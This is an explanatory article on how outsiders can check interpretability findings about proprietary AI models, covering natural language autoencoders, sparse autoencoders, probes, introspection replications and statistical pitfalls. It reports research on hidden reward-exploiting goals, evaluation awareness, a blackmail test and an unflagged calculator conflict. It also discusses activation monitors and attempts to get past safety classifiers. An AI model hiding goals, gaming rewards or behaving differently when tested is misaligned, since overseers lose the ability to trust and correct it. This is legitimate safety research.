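# Independent confirmation of interpretability findings on proprietary frontier AI models

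## What is an interpretability finding, and why can outsiders not rerun it?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model while it works, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the model's outputs. The largest AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, make interpretability claims about their own most capable ("frontier") models, and some of these claims now serve as safety evidence. Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments because they require the model's weights, which the developers keep private. Independent confirmation, meaning a check by people who have no stake in the result and are unlikely to repeat the original study's errors, therefore requires other methods.

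A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the learned numbers, usually many billions, that make up the trained model. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, and whoever holds them can run, inspect and alter the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. The model is a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a vector, a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. People can't interpret either weights or activations just by reading them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the inside of a model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

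An interpretability finding is a claim about what the numbers inside a model represent or do. For example, a finding might be that a certain direction in the activations represents honesty, or that the model chose a rhyme before it began the line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides one common method into three steps: researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test those hypotheses. Most of the difficulty in confirming a finding arises in the third step.

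### The main methods

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from texts they have already labeled, such as honest and dishonest statements. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, lists honesty, coordinates in space and time, and the state of a game among the things probes have located. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

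Steering is a way to test whether a model uses the information represented in its activations. The researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. The vector is often computed by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a matched prompt that differs in a single respect, such as mentioning a safety test. Concept injection is steering with a vector that represents a concept, then checking what the model says or does. Anthropic's introspection experiments, for example, tested whether the model could report the injected concept.

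A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or "features", without needing a list of concepts in advance. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of just a few features. A person or another model then names each feature by reading the snippets of text that activate it most strongly. This naming method can miss differences between features. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread report groups of features that look much alike by this test but affect the model's behaviour differently.

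Attribution graphs add the links between features by estimating which features contributed to which later ones, and finally to a particular word of output. The estimates come from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found that the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it started the second line of a couplet.

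Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. They are the most convenient of these tools to read and probably the easiest to overinterpret. The paper that introduced them contains a good example of a finding that should be checked.

### The NLA study and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the activation reconstructor (AR), receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. Training pushes down the average squared distance between the activation $h$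 and its reconstruction from the description $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\,\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the activation's information. The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6 to 0.8.

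The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the team first fine-tuned both halves on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it further. The team acknowledges that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. So at least the style of an NLA explanation, and possibly some of its content, comes from one model's guess about what happens inside another.

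Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early training versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA explanations referred to Russian before any plausible cue appeared in the prompt. The word "vodka" appeared later, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations referred to the eventual language well before the switch and almost never to other foreign languages. The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing corroboration in the paper, because the guess concerned something outside the NLA and could easily have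 been wrong.

In a second case, the user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and a rigged calculator returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers read this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive. Attribution graphs supported the idea that the model relied on its own calculation. A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the question itself and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output.

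The most consequential claim concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its behavior provides little evidence about how it will behave in use. The team took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. This method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in its written output.

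Nobody can observe what the model "believes", so the researchers tested the NLA measure by changing things that ought to affect the belief. The measured rate rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed level, though several of the differences were within noise. These results support only the claim that the measure and the belief move in the same direction. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, so the measure misses cases. The researchers recommend using it only to compare conditions.

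The paper also reports that NLA explanations confabulate, making false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stays roughly flat through training. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. But this could be established only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. It is unknown whether claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor cares about, follow the same pattern.

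One experiment had a known answer, because Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden aim. The aim was to exploit the biases of the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Automated auditors with an NLA could find this root cause without seeing any training data, and SAEs did not reliably help. However, the result depended on which layer the researchers examined. Explanations from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned the reward model. Those from NLAs two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the reward model, and the paper's main quantitative evaluations use NLAs at that depth. Finding no worrying explanations at one layer is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to worry about.

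### Why these findings now carry weight

A few years ago, a mistake in a paper like this would have mattered mainly to other researchers. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that can help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor of the written text to catch. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is the need to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, where the inquiry often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

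Lindsey thinks the declining value of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of the model-based reviewer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. If a finding about a model's internals is wrong, a monitor that relies on it may have a gap that nobody outside the company can notice.

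### Four kinds of check

"Checking" a finding can mean four different things, which the Russian-reply case illustrates. In a rerun, somebody repeats the original code on the original model, here the same early version of Opus 4.6, with the same prompt and the same NLA. In a reanalysis, other people apply their own methods, perhaps a probe for the user's supposed native language, to the original data or activations. In a new experiment, outsiders design and carry out a fresh test of the claim on the original model, for instance with new prompts. A replication tests the claim on a different model.

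An outsider with only the public API, the service through which a program sends text to a model and gets text back, can do none of the first three for a claim about internals, because the API provides no activations to read and no way to add a vector. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally, in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, that a closed model is not enough for mechanistic interpretability. Even open weights are only sometimes enough, because the work may also need training data or training code. The Russian case supports this, since the decisive evidence was in the training data.

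Outsiders can test behaviour through the API, but even these tests can be hard to repeat. The replies in Russian came from early training versions, and the API offers finished models. For the rigged calculator, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues redacted the system prompt, the standing instructions that came before the user's question, so an outsider could only build something similar. They printed the full prompt of a third experiment, which asks for a random odd number while a line of code indicates that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became more common. However, they report in an appendix that the set-up "appears non-replicable on the public API", apparently because the behaviour is sensitive to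 sampling settings.

An outsider who tried this prompt and failed to get the same result would learn almost nothing about the claim. Michaelov and colleagues explain that this problem is general because providers sometimes change models without announcing it, add hidden prompts and filters, and eventually retire the models, after which no outsider can repeat the work.

The remaining option is replication, which requires a model with public weights but no API. Developers have been fairly generous in supporting it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished NLAs for popular open models, with an interactive version on Neuronpedia. A well-funded university group could train an NLA itself, since the reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*,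 also released code and an open-model demonstration for the J++ lens, a newer tool for reading out concepts. Outsiders do use such methods. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the technique behind Anthropic's attribution graphs on a mechanism that was already understood. Such work tests the method, but it doesn't establish what Opus 4.6 was doing when it answered in Russian.

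### Why developers keep the weights closed

The NLA for Opus 4.6 could hardly have been part of that release, because its verbalizer is a retrained copy of Opus 4.6 and publishing it would come close to publishing the model.

Developers have serious reasons not to give outsiders a model's weights, and the simplest is the risk of theft. Weights are files, and anyone who steals a copy gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Every outside laboratory with a copy would be one more place to break into, and nobody can recall a leaked copy or update it when someone finds a flaw.

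Misuse is a related worry, because somebody with the weights could run the model without the safeguards a company can put around a model it hosts, and could also train away the model's tendency to refuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes testing one such safeguard, classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. The company paid outsiders to look for ways past the biological classifiers between April and September 2026 and built an automated system to do the same.

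Developers also want to protect trade secrets, and Michaelov and colleagues link the growing scarcity of information about commercial models to the wish to preserve competitive advantages. This reason deserves less deference when the question is whether a safety claim is true, because the same secrecy also shields the developer from correction. Disclosure would still hurt a developer commercially, and a company that disclosed alone would be giving its work to rivals.

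All three are reasons not to give out copies of the weights, but they are much weaker reasons not to let an outsider work under supervision on the developer's own machines, where the weights would stay. Anthropic accepts at least part of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

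## What errors must a confirmation be able to catch?

An outsider with full use of a developer's machines could still repeat a study exactly, including its mistakes. Most of the mistakes that matter here are honest ones that competent people make, often because a test was easier to pass than they realized.

### How far honest analysts diverge

A brain imaging project, the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), measured this problem by giving 70 research teams the same scans and asking them to test the same nine hypotheses (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*). The scans came from 108 people making decisions about gambles. For each hypothesis, the teams had to answer yes or no to whether a particular brain region was significantly active in relation to some feature of the task.

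Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report that no two teams chose the same workflow, and the teams' answers also differed. According to the figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, 84% of teams answered yes to one question, about 6% answered yes to each of three others, and between 22% and 37% answered yes to each of the remaining five. On one of those five, 26 teams said yes and 44 said no.

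NARPS measures disagreement rather than error, because nobody knows the right answers. If one outside team reanalyses the data behind an interpretability finding and disagrees with the developer, the difference may be only the ordinary spread between analysts. If the team agrees, a different team might still have disagreed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend performing and reporting several analyses of the same data, and the same advice seems right for a model's activations.

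### Free choices

Interpretability researchers choose the layer to examine, the strength of an intervention, the wording of the prompts and the examples to average over. The choice of layer alone can determine the result, as it did in the experiment on Haiku 3.5's hidden aim.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much such choices affect circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers think produce a particular behaviour. To find a circuit, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from an altered prompt, and records how much the output changes. The circuit consists of the connections with the largest average effect over many prompts. Testing every connection this way is slow, so most researchers approximate the effects using gradients.

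The team compared circuits by their overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In a small Llama model from Meta, two reasonable settings of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about picking a later year. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither is preferable by the usual measure of quality.

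The circuits also depended on the choice of examples. When the team redrew the set of prompts at random 100 times, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, the circuit also changed with the amount of noise the researchers used to corrupt the prompt. Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative.

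The three tasks were simple, and the models had at most about a billion weights. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, which isn't encouraging for frontier models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Unstable tools

Chance affects an SAE even when every choice is fixed, because training starts from random numbers that depend on a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

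Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, and when nine were trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well.

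A rerun would not reveal that features depend on the random seed, because the same code with the same seed produces the same features. Researchers can also compare SAEs that share a seed without realising it. Another group had matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed. They think the good match probably depended on it.

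Later work makes the instability look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Removing unstable features barely affected the model's predictions, whereas removing far fewer stable ones harmed them much more. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, as if each SAE had used different axes to describe that region. By pooling features from several SAEs and keeping the ones that recurred most, the team built a more stable SAE that reconstructed activations almost as well.

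So a claim about a single feature, such as "this is the model's deception feature", needs evidence that the feature still appears when the seed changes. A claim about a whole region of activation space may be safer. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the 30% figure comes from a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Better tools and more data do not always lead to a single answer, because incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

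Researchers found 85 different circuits in a network with six hidden neurons that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms, searched for places in the network where each might be running, and found perfect matches for both.

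Larger networks had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Nobody can count the explanations in a language model, so the problem may shrink at scale. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That is a reasonable defence of a claim like "steering in this direction reduces deception", which only has to be true as stated. It is a much weaker defence of "the model behaved well because it recognized a test", since a rival explanation would change what an auditor should conclude.

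### Structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported that activity in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested so many small volumes of brain that some passed by chance, and it did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

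In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, features from the random copies got similar interpretability scores to features from the trained models. The scores did not reflect that features from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those in the deeper layers of a trained model responded to more varied ones.

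Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons* reports that probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, beat guessing at every layer when predicting whether a film review was positive. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers evidently preserve enough information about the words for a probe to use. A probe for geographical coordinates held up better. In the final layers of a small Pythia model, it clearly beat the random version, although the vectors for individual words already contained much of the geographical information.

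Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE's feature directions instead of the model. They kept each direction near its random starting point, and the resulting SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. However, the restriction was loose, since a direction could still move by up to 37 degrees. When the team fixed the directions completely, one type of SAE explained only 58% of the variance instead of 85%.

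Their results on an artificial dataset are harder to dismiss. The dataset contained 3,200 known features. In its more realistic version, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. NLAs are a different tool, but similar caution applies to their reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Labels and AI graders

Putting a finding into words is partly a matter of judgment. SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand, so an AI model usually writes the labels and a second model, often a copy of the first, grades them. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the passages that activated it most. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to guess which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the restricted ones.

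A label can describe a much more abstract concept than its feature responds to. In one of the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied, a feature's three strongest examples all contained "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label, however, described nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only the label might think the network had a concept of ownership.

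Labels do contain information, since in tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy. But if the model that writes the labels and the model that grades them tend to miss the same errors, the grades won't reveal those errors. Using different graders helps, and so does not telling them which features came from a random network. Even a correct label can be used to support too strong a claim. In the introspection experiments, for instance, an injected vector might only make the model more likely to say a word.

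### Selective publication

A team may report only the layer, prompt or experiment that worked. If it tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A reader who sees one result can't tell whether the team tried others.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in interpretability, so the best guide is psychology. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* recounts how the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 experiments from leading psychology journals. The original studies reported a positive result 97% of the time, but the repetitions did so only 36% of the time. Selective publication, small samples and free choices in the analysis probably each explain part of that gap. AI developers have a further reason to publish selectively,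 because a finding that makes a model look safe also helps to sell it.

Registering an analysis in advance makes selective reporting easier to spot. Registration works best when outsiders can also see the registered studies that produced no findings.

### What the usual remedies fix

Researchers often answer these criticisms by pointing to causal interventions such as steering, which test whether the model uses a piece of information. Interventions can also separate rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example in which an input $X$, either 0 or 1, is copied to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

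$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

Either node alone is enough to reproduce the output, so the output could depend on only $A$, only $B$, or both. Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, but the output would stay 0 if it depended only on $B$. The same test on $B$ rules out the explanation using only $A$. In a large model, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations, and removing one pathway may not change the output because another compensates.

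A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the tool found the model's real components. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing SAE features could make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its other beliefs about Paris. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. The test includes a search through tens of thousands of features for the best ones to edit, and with that many candidates, even poor features may be good enough.

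Held-out tests, which use examples not used to develop the finding, catch results that depend on a lucky set of prompts, but they miss methods that would appear to succeed on any network. The BERT probes, for example, passed held-out tests but did no better than probes on random networks.

Stronger baselines deal with exactly that problem, and they can be cheap. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomized copies of the model and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. If $k$ do, the p-value is

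$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random copies of the network matches the real model's result, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. But this only shows that training made a difference, and many incompatible explanations of the trained model could pass the same test.

### Which check catches which error

A rerun is good at catching mistakes in the code and its use, such as a published number that the script doesn't produce. But a bug will usually give the same wrong answer again, so somebody has to read the code to find it. If the method is flawed, a perfect rerun only makes the flawed result look more reliable. The table assumes that outsiders do each check competently and use the remedies above where they apply.

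| Error | Rerun | Reanalysis | New experiment | Replication on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake | Yes, if someone also reads the code | Usually, because the analysts write their own code | Usually, if outsiders write their own code | Weakly; the models may really differ |
| Free choices | No | Yes, if several analysts vary the choices | Yes, with new prompts and settings fixed in advance | Partly; shows whether the choices work elsewhere |
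| Unstable tool | No; the same seed gives the same features | Yes, by retraining the tool with new seeds | Yes, if outsiders retrain the tool | Shows how unstable the method is in general |
| Several explanations that fit | No | Can reveal rivals but rarely decides between them | Best chance, through interventions on which the rivals disagree | No; another model may work differently |
| Structure in random networks | No | Partly, for example by shuffling the labels | Yes, with randomized copies of the model | Yes for the method, but not for the original finding |
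| Subjective labels and AI grading | No | Yes, with new labellers and graders | Yes, with new labellers and graders | Tests the grading method only |
| Selective publication | No | Only if outsiders also see the unpublished analyses | Shows whether the published result holds, but not what is missing | Weakly |

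## Can open models confirm a finding about a closed one?

Several groups have tried to replicate Anthropic's introspection experiments on open models. Their results conflict, partly because the models differ and partly because small changes to the experiment greatly affect the outcome. These attempts are a good guide to how much researchers can learn about a closed model from a surrogate model, an open one studied in its place.

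### The finding about Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models could notice a concept that a researcher had injected into their activations. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025. Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

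To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations $h$ at one layer just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average $\bar{h}$ over 100 other words. During the test, Lindsey added the vector to the same layer with a strength $\alpha$:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The injection began just before the question and continued while the model wrote its answer, which matters for some of the criticisms below.

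By Lindsey's definition, a model's report about its internal state is introspective if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the report is correct.
- **Grounding:** a different internal state would have led to a different report.
- **Internality:** the model did not work out the answer by reading what it had already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally registers that it is having the thought. A mere impulse to say "bread" does not count.

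Injecting a concept lets researchers test accuracy and grounding, because they know which concept they injected. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for metacognitive representation is only indirect.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met this standard in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to the appendix of the original version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials, so 20% means about 10 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. Picking the best combination from a sweep also tends to overstate the true rate.

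The controls were fairly thorough. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", produced no extra "yes" answers. Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, in case it was claiming detections only to get a chance to talk about the injected concept. The detection rate was still 18%. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. However, when Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

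Another experiment in the study is harder to dismiss as a bias towards "yes". Lindsey forced the model to say an irrelevant word and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident, but it more often claimed to have intended it if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into the activations before the forced word. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. Most outside work has concentrated on the detection question, so the forced-word result has had less scrutiny.

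### No successes in 400 trials

An independent researcher repeated the detection test on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model, and found no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false positives in 80 trials without one. The injection trials covered two concepts ("love" and text in capital letters), five strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination. The researcher injected the concepts at layer 84 of 126, about where injection had worked best in Claude. At low strengths Llama wrote coherent text that did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. Further tests at a range of strengths and at layers 70, 90 and 100 also produced no successes. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's training and is not general to large models.

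If every trial had the same chance of success $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no successes would be $(1-p)^{400}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$:

$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0075$$

So a uniform rate above about 0.75% would be hard to reconcile with the result, and Claude's 20% would be out of the question.

But 400 trials on two concepts are not 400 independent tests. If a model can't detect "love" the first time, it probably can't detect it the next time either. A standard rough correction divides the number of trials $n$ by a factor that depends on the number of trials per concept, $m$, and the correlation between trials on the same concept, $\rho$:

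$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 200$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the 400 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.75% to about 15%. The true correlation could be higher. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B. The model reported an injection about 66% of the time for the more detectable half of the concepts and about 9% for the rest.

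Another problem is that Claude's 20% comes from the best setting, whereas the 400 Llama trials are spread over several settings, most of which might be bad ones. Still, if Llama had a 20% success rate for "love" at any one combination of strength and prompt, the chance of seeing no successes in the 20 trials at that combination would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about two concepts at the settings it covered, but weak evidence about anything else. The researcher also had to compress the weights to 8 bits each to fit the model on affordable rented hardware, which may have disturbed the activations.

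### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts and got a positive result. With the injection at layer 30, Llama reported an injected thought in 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. It had no false positives in 50 controls.

The choice of layer probably explains much of the conflict. Llama's detection rate was lowest at layer 70 (4.3%), and its rate of correct naming was lowest at layer 80 (0.7%). A true rate of 0.7% would produce no successes in 400 independent trials about 6% of the time, so the null result is compatible with that rate even before any correction. The independent researcher copied the depth that suited Claude, which was apparently close to the worst depth for Llama. The figures are not exactly comparable, because Lederman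 and Mahowald left out incoherent answers, accepted settings where as few as 5% of answers were coherent, and used a lenient grader.

Their main claim is that the models detect that something is odd without identifying what it is. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer. When it named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it.

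Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. The detection rate barely changed, but for injections at the middle and later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that the model registers a disturbance, and that continuing the injection then pushes it towards the right word. If Claude works the same way, naming the concept correctly adds little to the evidence that it noticed anything.

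Lederman and Mahowald used tougher controls than Lindsey. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into a different model as to say so about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think there is a real effect at some layers. An earlier version of their paper interpreted the control about another model differently, so the conclusion depends partly on how the data are interpreted.

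### The effects of prompts and training

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked whether the model detected an injected thought, so any effect had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier text. The team read the probability of "yes" directly from the model, which reveals shifts too small to notice in a few hundred sampled answers.

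With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. An outsider who tried only the plain prompt would have reported a null result.

False positives hardly rose, which suggests that the document did not just make the model more likely to say "yes". Filler text of the same length helped much less with this version of the question. But the same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. The control questions are another reason for caution. The injection barely affected answers to clear factual questions, but it shifted answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model tends to get wrong, such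 as whether snakes have eyelids.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. With the best prompt, the model's answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. It never identified "cats" or "bread", but it did very well on "programming" and "death". A general tendency to say the injected word can't explain these results, because the injection was off when the model answered and the researchers had shuffled the list. The stored text might still contain traces of the concept without the model recognizing them as an injected thought.

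Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma and found "gate" features that make the model answer "no" by default, and features in earlier layers that respond to an injection and suppress those gates. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3% of the time) as when there was one. In OLMo, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

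Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a null result may partly reflect how a company trained its model to talk about itself. The team is not fully independent of the original study, since Lindsey was an adviser and the two lead researchers were in Anthropic's fellowship programme. But the model and the code are public, so anyone can rerun the experiment.

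### Simpler explanations

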